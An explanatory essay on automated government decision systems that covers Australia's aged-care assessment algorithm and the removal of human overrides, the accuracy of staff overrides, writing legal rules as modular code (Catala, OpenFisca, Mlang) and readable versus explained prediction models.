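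A rule can be hard to change because of the code and the people available to work on it, or because of the votes, notices and consultations that a change requires. An agency should keep the technical difficulty as low as it can for every choice, and set the procedural difficulty deliberately. For example, the town might let an official raise the income limit in line with inflation under a published formula, but require a council vote to lower it.

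How much procedure a choice needs depends mainly on who a bad change would hurt and whether they could get it reversed. The ban on using nationality protects people who may have no vote in the town, and a council that wants to cut spending may be tempted to drop it. The right to a hearing before a person and the duty to keep records need similar protection. The procedure can also make it easier to strengthen a protection than to weaken it. For example, strengthening one might take a simple majority and weakening it two-thirds. Similarly, any duty manager could be allowed to suspend automatic refusals, but only the head of service could restart them.

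### When easy change makes things worse

A critic could say that making rules easy to change helps bad governments as much as good ones. If staff can change an income limit in an afternoon, a council can cut off 300 families just as quickly, while rigid code would at least have slowed it down.

Rigid code is an unreliable protection. It obstructs improvements as much as cuts, and it hinders the agency least, because the agency controls the budget and the programmers. A formal procedure can target the changes people have reason to fear, and it gives opponents notice and somewhere to object.

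The objection is still partly right. A determined majority can abolish the two-thirds rule itself, and a procedure that stops a bad change this year may stop a good one in ten years. Procedures also work only if they cover the document in which the change is made. In Australia, new legal rules and a revised manual together removed an important power from assessors of older people, with a few days' notice.

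### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Support at Home is the Australian government's programme for older people who need help to keep living at home. An assessor, often a nurse or an allied health professional, visits or telephones the person and enters their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns the person a funding level, and another rates how urgently they need a place.

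The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, describes three layers in the funding algorithm. The first considers what the person can do, the second how well their present arrangements meet their needs, and the third "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others like it. The third layer, like the French risk score, consists of regression equations.

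#### From trial to launch

A royal commission recommended a single assessment process in 2021. In a three-month trial that began in April 2023, the department collected 22,002 assessments and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The review, one of the released papers, considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would operate alongside human funding decisions. Its scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

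The reviewers also found gaps in the trial data. Fewer than 3% of the assessments included the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Complaints about dementia later became prominent, but the department had revised the algorithm by then, so the trial data may not explain them.

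HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025) reports that early guidance, from May 2025, let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had buttons for doing so. A revised assessment manual took effect on 1 November 2025, alongside the new Aged Care Act and Support at Home, and limited overrides to residential care and certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. An assessor who thought someone at level 3 needed level 4 could no longer make the change. Assessment organisations reportedly learned of the new limits only days before they took effect.

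The department gave two reasons in the talking points its managers used when they telephoned these organisations. First, the Aged Care Rules 2025 set criteria for each level and, in the department's view, left nobody free to approve a different one. Second, the department argued that people with similar needs should receive similar funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This fairness argument is serious because public money for care is limited, and if some assessors are generous and others strict, an older person's help depends on who visits.

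The override button stayed in the software. Assessors who pressed it still had to enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the organisation concerned. This restriction came from the law and the manual, and the code would have allowed the change, so an agency that checked only its software for lock-in would have missed the restriction.

Oddly, the regression equations, which affect everybody's funding, also appeared easier to change than one person's result. According to an internal email from October 2025, the Rules contain the first two layers of the algorithm but not the equations, which suggests that the department could adjust the equations without amending the Rules. Letting an assessor correct one person's result would need a change in the law.

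#### Complaints and requests for review

People who disagree with their funding level can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days. In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao counts 989 requests for review after the launch, compared with 170 in the whole 2024–25 financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606. It confirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 requests had no legal standing. These figures do not account for the other 65 finalised cases.

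Of the 224 decisions that the department either confirmed or changed on review, it changed 132 (59%). People with doubtful results are the most likely to ask for a review, and someone who is very ill may never ask, so this is not the algorithm's error rate. The rise in requests also doesn't show that the algorithm was worse than the assessors before it, because the whole programme changed on the same day. But the 132 corrections show that the tool's results were sometimes wrong by the department's own standards, and that the department corrected them only after a formal request.

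Individual complaints suggest what could go wrong. HelloCare describes a woman with vascular dementia who needed round-the-clock care but was classed by the tool as having no impairment. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that a family told the Ombudsman their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten or eleven months. On 3 June 2026 the government created a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly failed to detect how fast they were deteriorating. That helped the group whose problem had become public, but people with other fast-progressing illnesses still depended on the general rule.

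By then Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, had a bill before the Senate. It would let qualified assessors change a result on clinical grounds, require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since the launch the right to be reassessed if they believed the algorithm's result was wrong.

#### The Ombudsman's report

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, published his findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they thought clinically inappropriate. The department had also not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that miscalculated welfare debts.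 One called for publication of the rules and algorithms, plain-language explanations and a route to review, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions.

His report supports the conclusion that nobody outside the department could check the algorithm's results and that assessors who noticed a mistake could not fix it. His investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one, so the report does not prove that the algorithm assesses people badly.

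Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". In the email about the equations a year earlier, a departmental official had written that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a regression is easy to read for someone who has it, but the public did not. On 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report, the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

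The department and Anderson also disagreed about testing. The department cited its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that these concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. If the department kept records of how often and why assessors adjusted results while they still could, those records would be more useful for deciding whether to keep the override than the size of either dataset.

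His harshest criticism, quoted in Orange City Life, was that the department "may still not, understand key components of the legal framework it created". This fits the history of the override. The May guidance let the assessor decide the final funding level, but by November the department read the Rules as giving that decision to the algorithm. An inventory with one line for "final funding level" and one named owner would have exposed the contradiction before the launch.

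#### The reply and the Senate committee

Anderson recommended a law that would let the officials who formally make the decisions replace the tool's result with their own decision if the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed instead to an escalation process for complex cases, which the government had announced before the report came out. According to Liao, assessors can change the information entered into the tool, but the algorithm still determines the funding.

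Letting assessors change the answers but not the result gives them a reason to choose answers that produce the result they think is right. Doing so would override the algorithm without a record of the reasons, and would spoil the data for anyone who later wanted to improve the algorithm.

The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also promised an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, to be published in the first half of that year. The Ombudsman doubted that referral to the department would be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

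In November 2026 a Senate committee went further in an interim report with 19 recommendations. It called for an immediate change in the law to let people intervene at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Labor senators, whose party is in government, reserved their position until the final report. The committee extended its inquiry by a year, to November 2027. The department took away assessors' power to adjust funding levels in a matter of weeks. If the government waits for the final report before acting, assessors will have been without that power for two years.

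### How well people correct algorithms

Research on human oversight gives mixed support for the assumption, common in the Australian debate, that a qualified assessor who disagrees with the algorithm is right.

People sometimes accept a computer's result against the evidence in front of them, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) with a simulated flight task. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. These were volunteers in a laboratory, but fear of blame, which the EDPS mentions as a reason not to override, could push officials in the same direction.

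Staff can also notice mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied call screeners who used Allegheny County's score. A technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had information about the family from the call and the records.

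In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), when bail judges overrode a risk algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

These studies suggest that an override helps when the person using it has relevant information that the program lacks. An assessor who has watched someone try to stand up in their kitchen may well have such information, but one who has only spoken to them briefly by telephone has less to add. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. That weakens the case for relying on their overrides, but also the case for relying on the algorithm, because the same assessors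 supply its inputs.

Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that even good assessors disagree with one another, and that experts' scores were the basis for estimating how much support people needed. It adds that the tool combines 11 clinical instruments, each with its own error rate, and that the errors compound. If an assessor used all 11 and each was right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be right in only 57% of assessments (0.95 to the power of 11). The real effect is probably smaller, since assessors use only the instruments that a case requires and many errors would not move anyone to another level. No study has established how well such combined assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare, so there is no reliable standard for judging either the algorithm's results or its critics' objections.

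### A net gain of twenty cases

To judge whether overrides improve decisions, an agency needs to know what share of wrong results staff correct and what share of right results they change to wrong ones. Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 cases and gets 800 wrong. Staff review all the cases and correct 60% of the wrong results, which is 480, but they also change 5% of the 9,200 right results to wrong ones, which is 460. The number of wrong results falls only from 800 to 780.

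The staff in this example are fairly good. They are twelve times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one (60% against 5%). But there are 11.5 right results for every wrong one, so if they were less than 11.5 times as likely, their changes would introduce more errors than they corrected. This threshold rises with the algorithm's accuracy, so a more accurate algorithm needs reviewers who are better at telling wrong results from right ones.

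It follows that avoiding bad overrides is worth more than finding extra mistakes. Each percentage point off the 5% saves 92 cases, while each point added to the 60% saves only 8. The following table uses assumed effects to show what different measures would have to achieve:

| Arrangement | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff may override any result | 480 | 460 | 20 |
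| Training raises the correction rate to 75% | 600 | 460 | 140 |
| Written reasons cut spoiled results to 2%, but also cut corrections to 50% | 400 | 184 | 216 |
| Staff may override only in 1,000 complex cases, of which 400 are wrong | 240 | 30 | 210 |

Training that only makes staff more suspicious of the algorithm could raise both rates and do harm. Training should instead focus on facts the program cannot take into account, such as a disease that will get much worse within weeks. Requiring staff to write down a reason may discourage overrides based on a vague feeling. It will also discourage some good overrides, especially by staff with a full caseload, but in the example the agency still benefits overall.

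The arrangement in the last row works because 40% of the results in complex cases are wrong, compared with 4% in the others. In the 9,000 simpler cases, the same staff would correct 240 wrong results but make 430 correct ones wrong. An agency can only use this arrangement if it can tell in advance which cases are complex, and it doesn't help people whose difficulty doesn't fit the definition.

Without sampling, the agency has to guess the two rates, although sampling alone does not improve any decision. In the first row, staff override 940 results and are right in 480 of them, or 51%. Independent assessors could re-examine 200 of the overrides without knowing which answer came from the algorithm, which would estimate that percentage to within about seven percentage points. The agency also needs to sample the 9,060 results that staff accepted, because 320 of those are wrong and checking only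 the overrides would miss them. A sample of 500 would include about 18 of these errors.

The independent assessors should record the size and direction of each error as well as counting cases, because some errors matter more than others. For example, moving a person with dementia from no help to daily care matters more than giving someone else one extra hour of cleaning. The people harmed by an override also need their own way to seek a review, since they are different from the people it helps.

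Australia's planned review route for exceptional circumstances resembles the last row of the table. Whether it is better than a general power to override depends on how many wrong results fall outside the government's eventual definition of "exceptional". The independent review due in 2027 could estimate that number by having clinicians reassess a random sample of people, including those who never complained.

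## Writing rules so that they can be changed one at a time

Once an agency has decided which choices belong in code, its programmers have to write them so that somebody can later change one without disturbing the rest. An invented monthly benefit is small enough to show how. The most anyone can receive is 500, and claimants lose half of whatever they earn above an allowance of 200:

award = 500 − 0.5 × (earnings − allowance)

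A claimant who earns 800 receives 500 − 0.5 × 600 = 200. If the allowance rises to 300 on 1 July, the same claimant receives 500 − 0.5 × 500 = 250.

### Rules, parameters, data and interface

A programmer in a hurry could write this benefit as a single block of code that reads the form, subtracts 200, finishes the calculation and prints the letter. The number 200 would probably appear in the calculation, in the help text on the form and in the letter. To change it in July, someone would have to find every copy and leave alone any 200 that means something else.

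A modular program keeps its rules, parameters, data and interface separate. The rules are the formula and its conditions. The parameters are the maximum, the share of earnings deducted and the allowance. The data are facts about the claimant, such as earnings of 800 in June. The interface is what people see, including forms and letters. The formula refers to the allowance by name, and the letter displays whatever value the calculation used, so raising the allowance takes one new line in a table. Rewording the form's help text cannot change anyone's award.

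Several programs can also share the same rules. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) proposes writing the rules once and translating them automatically into the languages used by an agency's payment system, its online calculator and its economists' models. If each team writes its own version, the calculator may show a claimant an entitlement of 250 while the payment system pays 200.

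### A date for every value

If staff simply replace 200 with 300, the program can no longer recalculate June. OpenFisca, an open-source program for modelling tax and benefit law, avoids this by storing each value with the date from which it applies. The invented benefit could use a similar table, with a further column for the date on which staff entered the value:

| Parameter | Value | Applies from | Entered on |
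|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum award | 500 | 1 January | 10 December |
| Share of earnings deducted | 0.5 | 1 January | 10 December |
| Allowance | 200 | 1 January | 10 December |
| Allowance | 300 | 1 July | 15 May |

Suppose the claimant appeals in September against the award for June. The program has to look up the allowance for June, whenever it runs, and again produce 200. With September's allowance it would produce 250, and the agency would wrongly conclude that it had underpaid her by 50. If the allowance had instead fallen to 100 in July, the same mistake would produce 150, and the agency would wrongly treat 50 of her award as a debt.

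The law that applied in June also governs facts about June that emerge later. If the claimant proves in September that she earned only 600 in June, the correct award for June is 500 − 0.5 × 400 = 300. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues likewise argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) that reviewers of a contested decision need the inputs, the circumstances and the version of the system from the time of the decision.

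The "entered on" column is for backdated changes. If the legislature decides in August that the allowance of 300 should apply from 1 June, the claimant is now owed 250 for June, but the official who awarded 200 made no mistake. With both dates, a reviewer can work out what the claimant is owed today and whether the original decision was right at the time.

Formulas need dates for the same reason. An old formula has to stay in the program until the time limits for appeals and corrections have passed, because until then someone can reopen an award that used it. The longer those limits are, the more the program grows before the agency can start deleting old rules.

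### Code beside the law

In *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (1992), Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen recommended building legal programs so that each part corresponds to an identifiable part of the legal text. They called this *isomorphism*. When the legislature amends an article, the programmers know which code to change, and a lawyer can compare the code with the article.

The law behind the invented benefit might have three articles:

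| Legal text | Code |
|---|---|
| Article 1. The award is the maximum, less half of any earnings above the allowance. | General rule: award = maximum − share × (earnings − allowance) |
| Article 2. A person who earns no more than the allowance receives the maximum. | Exception: if earnings ≤ allowance, award = maximum |
| Article 3. No award is below zero. | Exception: if the general rule gives less than 0, award = 0 |

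Without Article 2, the formula would pay 550 in June to someone who earned 100.

Statutes often put the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Ordinary programs tend to check special cases first, so the programmer has to rearrange the law. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that keeps the law's order. Its main example is a section of the American tax code that lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. A later paragraph raises that limit to $500,000 for certain married couples. In Catala, the programmer writes the $500,000 limit as an exception next to the later paragraph and leaves the earlier code unchanged. The language's tutorial, *Legislative text implementation*, advises keeping each piece of code as short and as close to the sentence that justifies it as possible.

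Catala also reveals some conflicts between rules. Suppose a new Article 4 gives 450 to anyone who started a job that month. A wowho started work on 28 June and has not yet received any pay qualifies for 500 under Article 2 and for 450 under Article 4. If the programmer has not specified which exception takes priority, a Catala program stops and reports an error. An ordinary chain of "if" statements would apply whichever exception came first, and perhaps nobody would notice that the law was unclear. But stopping delays her payment, so the team should look for such overlaps before the new article takes effect.

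### Tests from decided cases

A test consists of the facts of a case, a date and the result that the program should produce. Two obvious tests for the invented benefit are earnings of 800 in June, which should give 200, and the same earnings in July, which should give 250. Other tests should use earnings exactly on a boundary, such as 200 or 1,200 in June. Appeals and court rulings supply situations that the designers never imagined, for which someone with authority has already decided the answer.

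Each test should name the provision or ruling behind its expected result. If an amendment changes that result, the team can ask whether the legislature intended the change. Rulings can also be wrong, so somebody has to withdraw tests as well as add them. A test that followed the High Court's 2019 reading of the Universal Credit regulations would have had the wrong expected result once the Court of Appeal rejected that reading in 2020.

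Tests written by lawyers are expensive. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed staff in a French administration and learned that budget limits reduced the number and quality of these tests.

### A change that no parameter can express

Suppose the legislature now decides that pay should count in the month a claimant earned it, a rule that would have prevented the early-payday problem in Universal Credit. The meaning of "earnings" changes, but the formula and every value in the parameter table stay the same.

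For example, a claimant earns 800 for her work in June, but her employer pays her on 1 July. The old rule counts wages in the month they are paid, so she has no June earnings and the agency pays her 500 for that month. The new rule counts the wage as June earnings even though it arrives in July, so the program has to reopen June, reduce the award to 200 and handle the 300 overpayment. Under the old rule, the program never had to reopen a month because a wage had arrived.

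| Part of the system | Raising the allowance | Counting pay when earned |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Nothing | A way to divide a payment that covers two months |
| Parameters | One new line | Nothing |
| Data | Nothing | The dates of the work behind every payment |
| Interface | Nothing, if letters display the stored value | New questions for employers or claimants; letters about corrected awards |
| Past awards | Nothing | Reopened whenever pay arrives late |
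| Tests | New results from July | Dates of work and payment in every test |

Modular design still helps here, because programmers can find everything that uses "earnings" and leave the formula alone. But they cannot confine the change to one module, and employers may have to change their own payroll software.

France made a change of this kind to housing benefit on 1 January 2021. The benefit had depended on income from the year before last and now depends on income from the last twelve months, according to *Reform of housing benefit and the means-tested thresholds for social security benefits* by IPP, a French research institute. The income figure used to stay the same all year but now changes during the year, so the agency repeatedly needs recent income data. IPP's *Real-time housing support* points out that the amount people receive also changes whenever the two measures of their income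 differ.

### Rewriting the French income-tax program

An unforeseen change can also spoil a design that started out fairly modular. In 1990 the French tax authority, the DGFiP, created a language called M for calculating income tax. Programmers could write M's rules in any order, and the computer worked out which to calculate first. Later in the 1990s, the authority wanted to run the whole calculation twice, with slightly different inputs, to show taxpayers the effect of a reform. M couldn't express this, and the authority lacked the expertise to extend the language.

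Its programmers therefore wrote the extra step in C, a general-purpose language, and kept adding special cases. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) reports 35,000 lines of this C code alongside about 90,000 lines of M. The authority published most of the M rules but withheld the C code, fearing that attackers might exploit it, so outsiders could not reproduce anyone's tax calculation.

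The researchers set out to build Mlang, a new compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). First they had to find out exactly what M's instructions did, which took more than a year. For instance, M distinguishes a blank box on the tax form from a zero. A blank plus 5 is 5, but a blank times 5 is still a blank, and the authority's programmers had added "+ 0" in many places to turn blanks into zeros. M also rounded numbers by adding 0.50005 instead of the usual 0.5, so 2.49996 became 3. The researchers first typed made-up cases into the public tax simulator and compared the answers. Later, the authority let them read the old compiler's source code in its offices, on condition that they took no information away.

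The researchers also designed a small companion language, M++, to replace the C code. In the old system, a value left over from one run of the calculation could in principle have affected the next. Rewriting the repeated runs in M++ let them confirm that this did not happen.

#### Testing that old and new agree

The authority's lawyers write its tests by hand every year. The researchers extracted 476 usable tests from those they could obtain. They discarded many others, partly because some described situations that the current tax code no longer allows, which is a good reason to date tests as well as parameters. They then created 1,267 more by randomly altering the official tests. Mlang matched the old system on all of these, but the altered tests reached even fewer parts of the program than the originals.

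The researchers next used a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates large numbers of inputs and looks for ones that make a program behave in new ways. It produced about 30,000 valid tax returns, which they reduced to 275. These reached parts of the calculation that the official tests had missed and exposed several bugs in Mlang. The researchers could not check agreement for tax adjusted after an audit, because the authority had not shared its tests for those cases. By September 2022, Mlang passed all the authority's private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021, according to the project's own page, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*.

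According to the page, Mlang's tests show only that it reproduces the authority's calculation. If the old program applies the tax code incorrectly, an exact copy will too. Whenever the old and new programs in a rewrite give different results, someone therefore has to check both results against the law, because either program may be wrong. Some of the matching results should be checked too.

The new compiler also didn't make the rules themselves easier to read. *Catala* (2022), a paper in a French computing journal, prints an expression from the M code and concludes that only the person who wrote the expression could tell which article of law it implements. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) suggests that M++ lets people understand and debate French tax law in new ways. This seems generous, since M++ mainly controls the repeated runs and the tax rules are still in M.

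In 2020 the researchers expected the authority to process all French returns with Mlang within a few years. The software company OCamlPro has since worked on a production version. The researchers' copy of the code became read-only on 30 January 2026, and the *Mlang* page in the government catalogue data.code.gouv.fr lists the compiler under the authority's account. The authority has probably taken over the project, but none of this shows that Mlang now calculates people's actual tax.

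### Starting again from the legal text

An agency can also ignore the old code and write new rules directly from the law. Merigoux reports doing this in Catala for French housing benefit. His team collected 106 pages of law and wrote 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer worked side by side for 50 hours, and legal research and other programming took another 120. They found that the executive order gave €459 where it should have given €59.47, and that a table of parameters was missing. The government corrected both in July 2022.

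The team behind Catala had earlier coded French family benefits from 27 articles of law. When they compared their program with the OpenFisca code behind an official online calculator, they found that OpenFisca applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories, whom the law exempts. OpenFisca's maintainers fixed the mistake.

These results suggest that close reading with a programmer finds real errors in a modest amount of time. They are a poor guide to the work needed to replace a whole system, since the French family benefits fund has 6.9 million lines of code in COBOL, an old business language, for its various benefits. The 170 hours measure how long it took to write the rules, but the main advantage expected of isomorphism is that later amendments will take less work. Testing this would require following a program through several years of new laws. Catala is still young,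 and its package page, OCaml's *catala*, describes it as a research project.

The method also depends on lawyers being able to check the code. Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 law students who had never programmed. The students spent ten minutes reading the code for the American home-sale rule, then had 15 minutes to ask questions. The researchers had hidden an error in the code by reversing a comparison, swapping "at most" and "at least". Seven students said afterwards that they could certify the code, but only two of them spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging after so little training, and the students were also unfamiliar with American tax law. But a simple test would have exposed the error, so an agency should not rely on reading alone.

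This matters even more if a language model drafts the code, because the reviewers have not worked through the law themselves. Errors also compound across articles, as they can across the Australian tool's clinical instruments. If a model translated each article correctly 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 27 articles of the family benefit right only 58% of the time. The agency should therefore measure errors in complete awards, using decided cases that the model has not seen.

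### When the coded version settles the meaning

Supporters of *rules as code* want governments to publish an official coded version of a law alongside its text, ideally while they are still drafting it. Drafters could then catch gaps like the missing table before anyone relied on the law. Critics reply that the programmers' choices may settle what the law means.

Many such choices look trivial. The American home-sale rule requires an owner to have lived in the home for two years, and the Catala program counts this as 730 days. Here a regulation had already defined a year as 365 days, but often no such definition exists. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how its authors, who had no access to the official program for French housing benefit, wrote their own and interviewed the officials who draft the law. It identifies three types of small programming choice that had escaped notice.

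The airline example used by Aler Tubella and colleagues shows how a choice of this kind could gain legal force. After a competitor went bankrupt, Lufthansa had to show that its fares were comparable to previous years' prices. The researchers suggest defining "comparable" as within 30% of the average of the past five years. They would like regulators to approve such rules in advance, so that a company could defeat a complaint by showing that it had followed them. Companies would then know which fares were safe, but passengers could no longer argue that a 29% rise was abusive in the circumstances, even though no legislator chose the 30% limit.

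Supporters can answer that every automated system contains an interpretation of the law, and that people can challenge a published one more easily than one hidden in an agency's computer. This is convincing as long as courts and appeal staff go back to the legal text. If they only rerun the official program, they will confirm its interpretation every time, which is the interpretive entrenchment Almada describes. A law that provides for a coded version should therefore state that the text prevails, and the agency should publish a list of the points where its programmers had to choose an interpretation.

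Anyone turning law into code should also avoid promising too close a match between the two. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, records that Catala's developers aimed for "semantic equivalence with the law itself". Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, more cautiously says the programmer is responsible for making sure that the program captures the letter and intent of the law. Someone also has to be in charge of the official version. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) describes Mes Aides, an open-source French benefits calculator that anyone could use. The government merged it into a larger platform in 2020 after internal disputes over authority.

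Critics also object that modular design eases only the changes its designers foresaw, and the history of M supports this objection. A team that has already counted past amendments to decide what to encode can also use them to test its modules, by checking whether each amendment would have needed a new parameter value, a new rule or changes throughout the system. If most would have needed changes throughout, the rules are probably divided into the wrong modules.

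It can also help to store facts in more detail than today's rules require. If the invented agency had kept the work dates for every payment, it could have switched to counting pay when it is earned without first collecting new data. But data protection law may forbid collecting personal details for a possible future use, and employers would have to supply dates that the agency might never use. The agency has a better case for keeping details that already appear on the payslips it receives.

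## Choosing a model that people can read, and testing its explanations

When a computer estimates a model from past cases, nobody writes its rules individually, so programmers cannot match each rule to an article of law. The agency can still choose what kind of formula the computer fits. Some kinds produce a model that staff can read in full and correct by hand, while others produce thousands or millions of weights, which people can study only through a separate explanation.

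### Three kinds of readable model

A *points score* adds up small whole numbers. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), prints one for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
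| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and the risk rises with each additional point to 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%, while a 45-year-old with the same record has 0 points and a risk of 26.9%. A computer chose the facts and the points, though an experienced officer might have written something similar.

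A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the case. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. CORELS, the program that found this list, looks for the lowest value of

share of past cases wrong + λ × number of rules

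where λ is the accuracy the designers would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ at 0.01, three rules that get 33% of cases wrong score 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. If a fourth rule reduces the errors to 32.5%, the total rises to 0.325 + 0.04 = 0.365, so the program leaves that rule out. The value of λ belongs on the agency's list of value choices, because somebody bears the cost of the missing rule. A readable list can also be unfair, but at least anyone can see that this one predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even if he has no record.

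An *additive model* has one curve for each input and adds up their heights. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, write it as

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, g(y) is the logarithm of the odds, β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve. In their model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, the age curve rises from about −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for patients in their nineties. The difference is 0.9, so the older patient's odds of dying are about 2.5 times (e^0.9) those of an otherwise identical younger patient.

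Every points score is a linear model, and every linear model is an additive one, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains. An additive model can include a few pairs of inputs that act together, but according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), it loses accuracy when the risk depends on many facts in combination. An example is a drug that harms only older patients with weak kidneys who also take a second drug.

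### Explaining a model that nobody can read

For a more complex model, developers can produce a post hoc explanation of each result. One method, *local approximation*, tries the model on cases close to the person's own and fits a simple line to the answers. It chooses the line that minimises

Σ closeness × (model's output − line's output)²

Suppose a lender's risk score equals the square of a person's debt in thousands of pounds. For debts of 3, 4 and 5, the scores are 9, 16 and 25, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 8 points for every £1,000. Someone who owes £4,000 can use this line to estimate how a small change in debt would affect their score, but if they repaid the whole debt, it would predict a score of about −15 instead of the actual 0.

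*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model, they divide the difference between a person's score and a reference score among the inputs. The contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that excludes *i*, and v(S) is the model's average output given only the inputs in S. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when it adds input *i*.

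Suppose another lender's model gives an applicant 30 points for a missed payment alone, 20 for a recent move alone, 60 for both, and 10 for neither. Amir has both. The missed payment raises his score by 20 if it is added first and by 40 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The recent move raises the score by 10 or 30, so its Shapley value is 20. The two values add up to 50, the difference between Amir's score of 60 and the reference score of 10.

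The result depends on the reference. If the lender compares Amir with an applicant who has also missed a payment but hasn't moved, the missed payment contributes 0 and the move contributes 30, although his score is still 60 and the model is the same. A lender could therefore truthfully blame either fact, so it should state the reference when it gives an explanation of this kind.

A *counterfactual* is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision. If the lender rejects scores of 40 or more, Amir would have qualified without the missed payment (20 points) or without the move (30 points). Both statements are true, but he couldn't learn from either one that the combination was the problem. The lender may also change the model before he applies again, so neither statement guarantees that he would qualify then.

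### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin argues that agencies should use a readable model for high-stakes decisions when they can, rather than rely on such explanations. An explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be as complicated as the model, so a simple one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell whether their case is one of those.

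An explanation can predict a model's results correctly but give the wrong reason for them. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its results, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. This would not make the score fair, but it would call for a different remedy, because race could not be removed as an input if the model did not use it.

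She adds that complicated systems make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, independently of the others, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The three-rule list above needs only age, sex and prior offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

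COMPAS is hard to read mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could read the model if the company published it. Contracts and laws are the way to address this secrecy, rather than a better algorithm.

Her most disputed claim is that choosing a readable model usually doesn't reduce accuracy, at least when the data are tables with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm would have.

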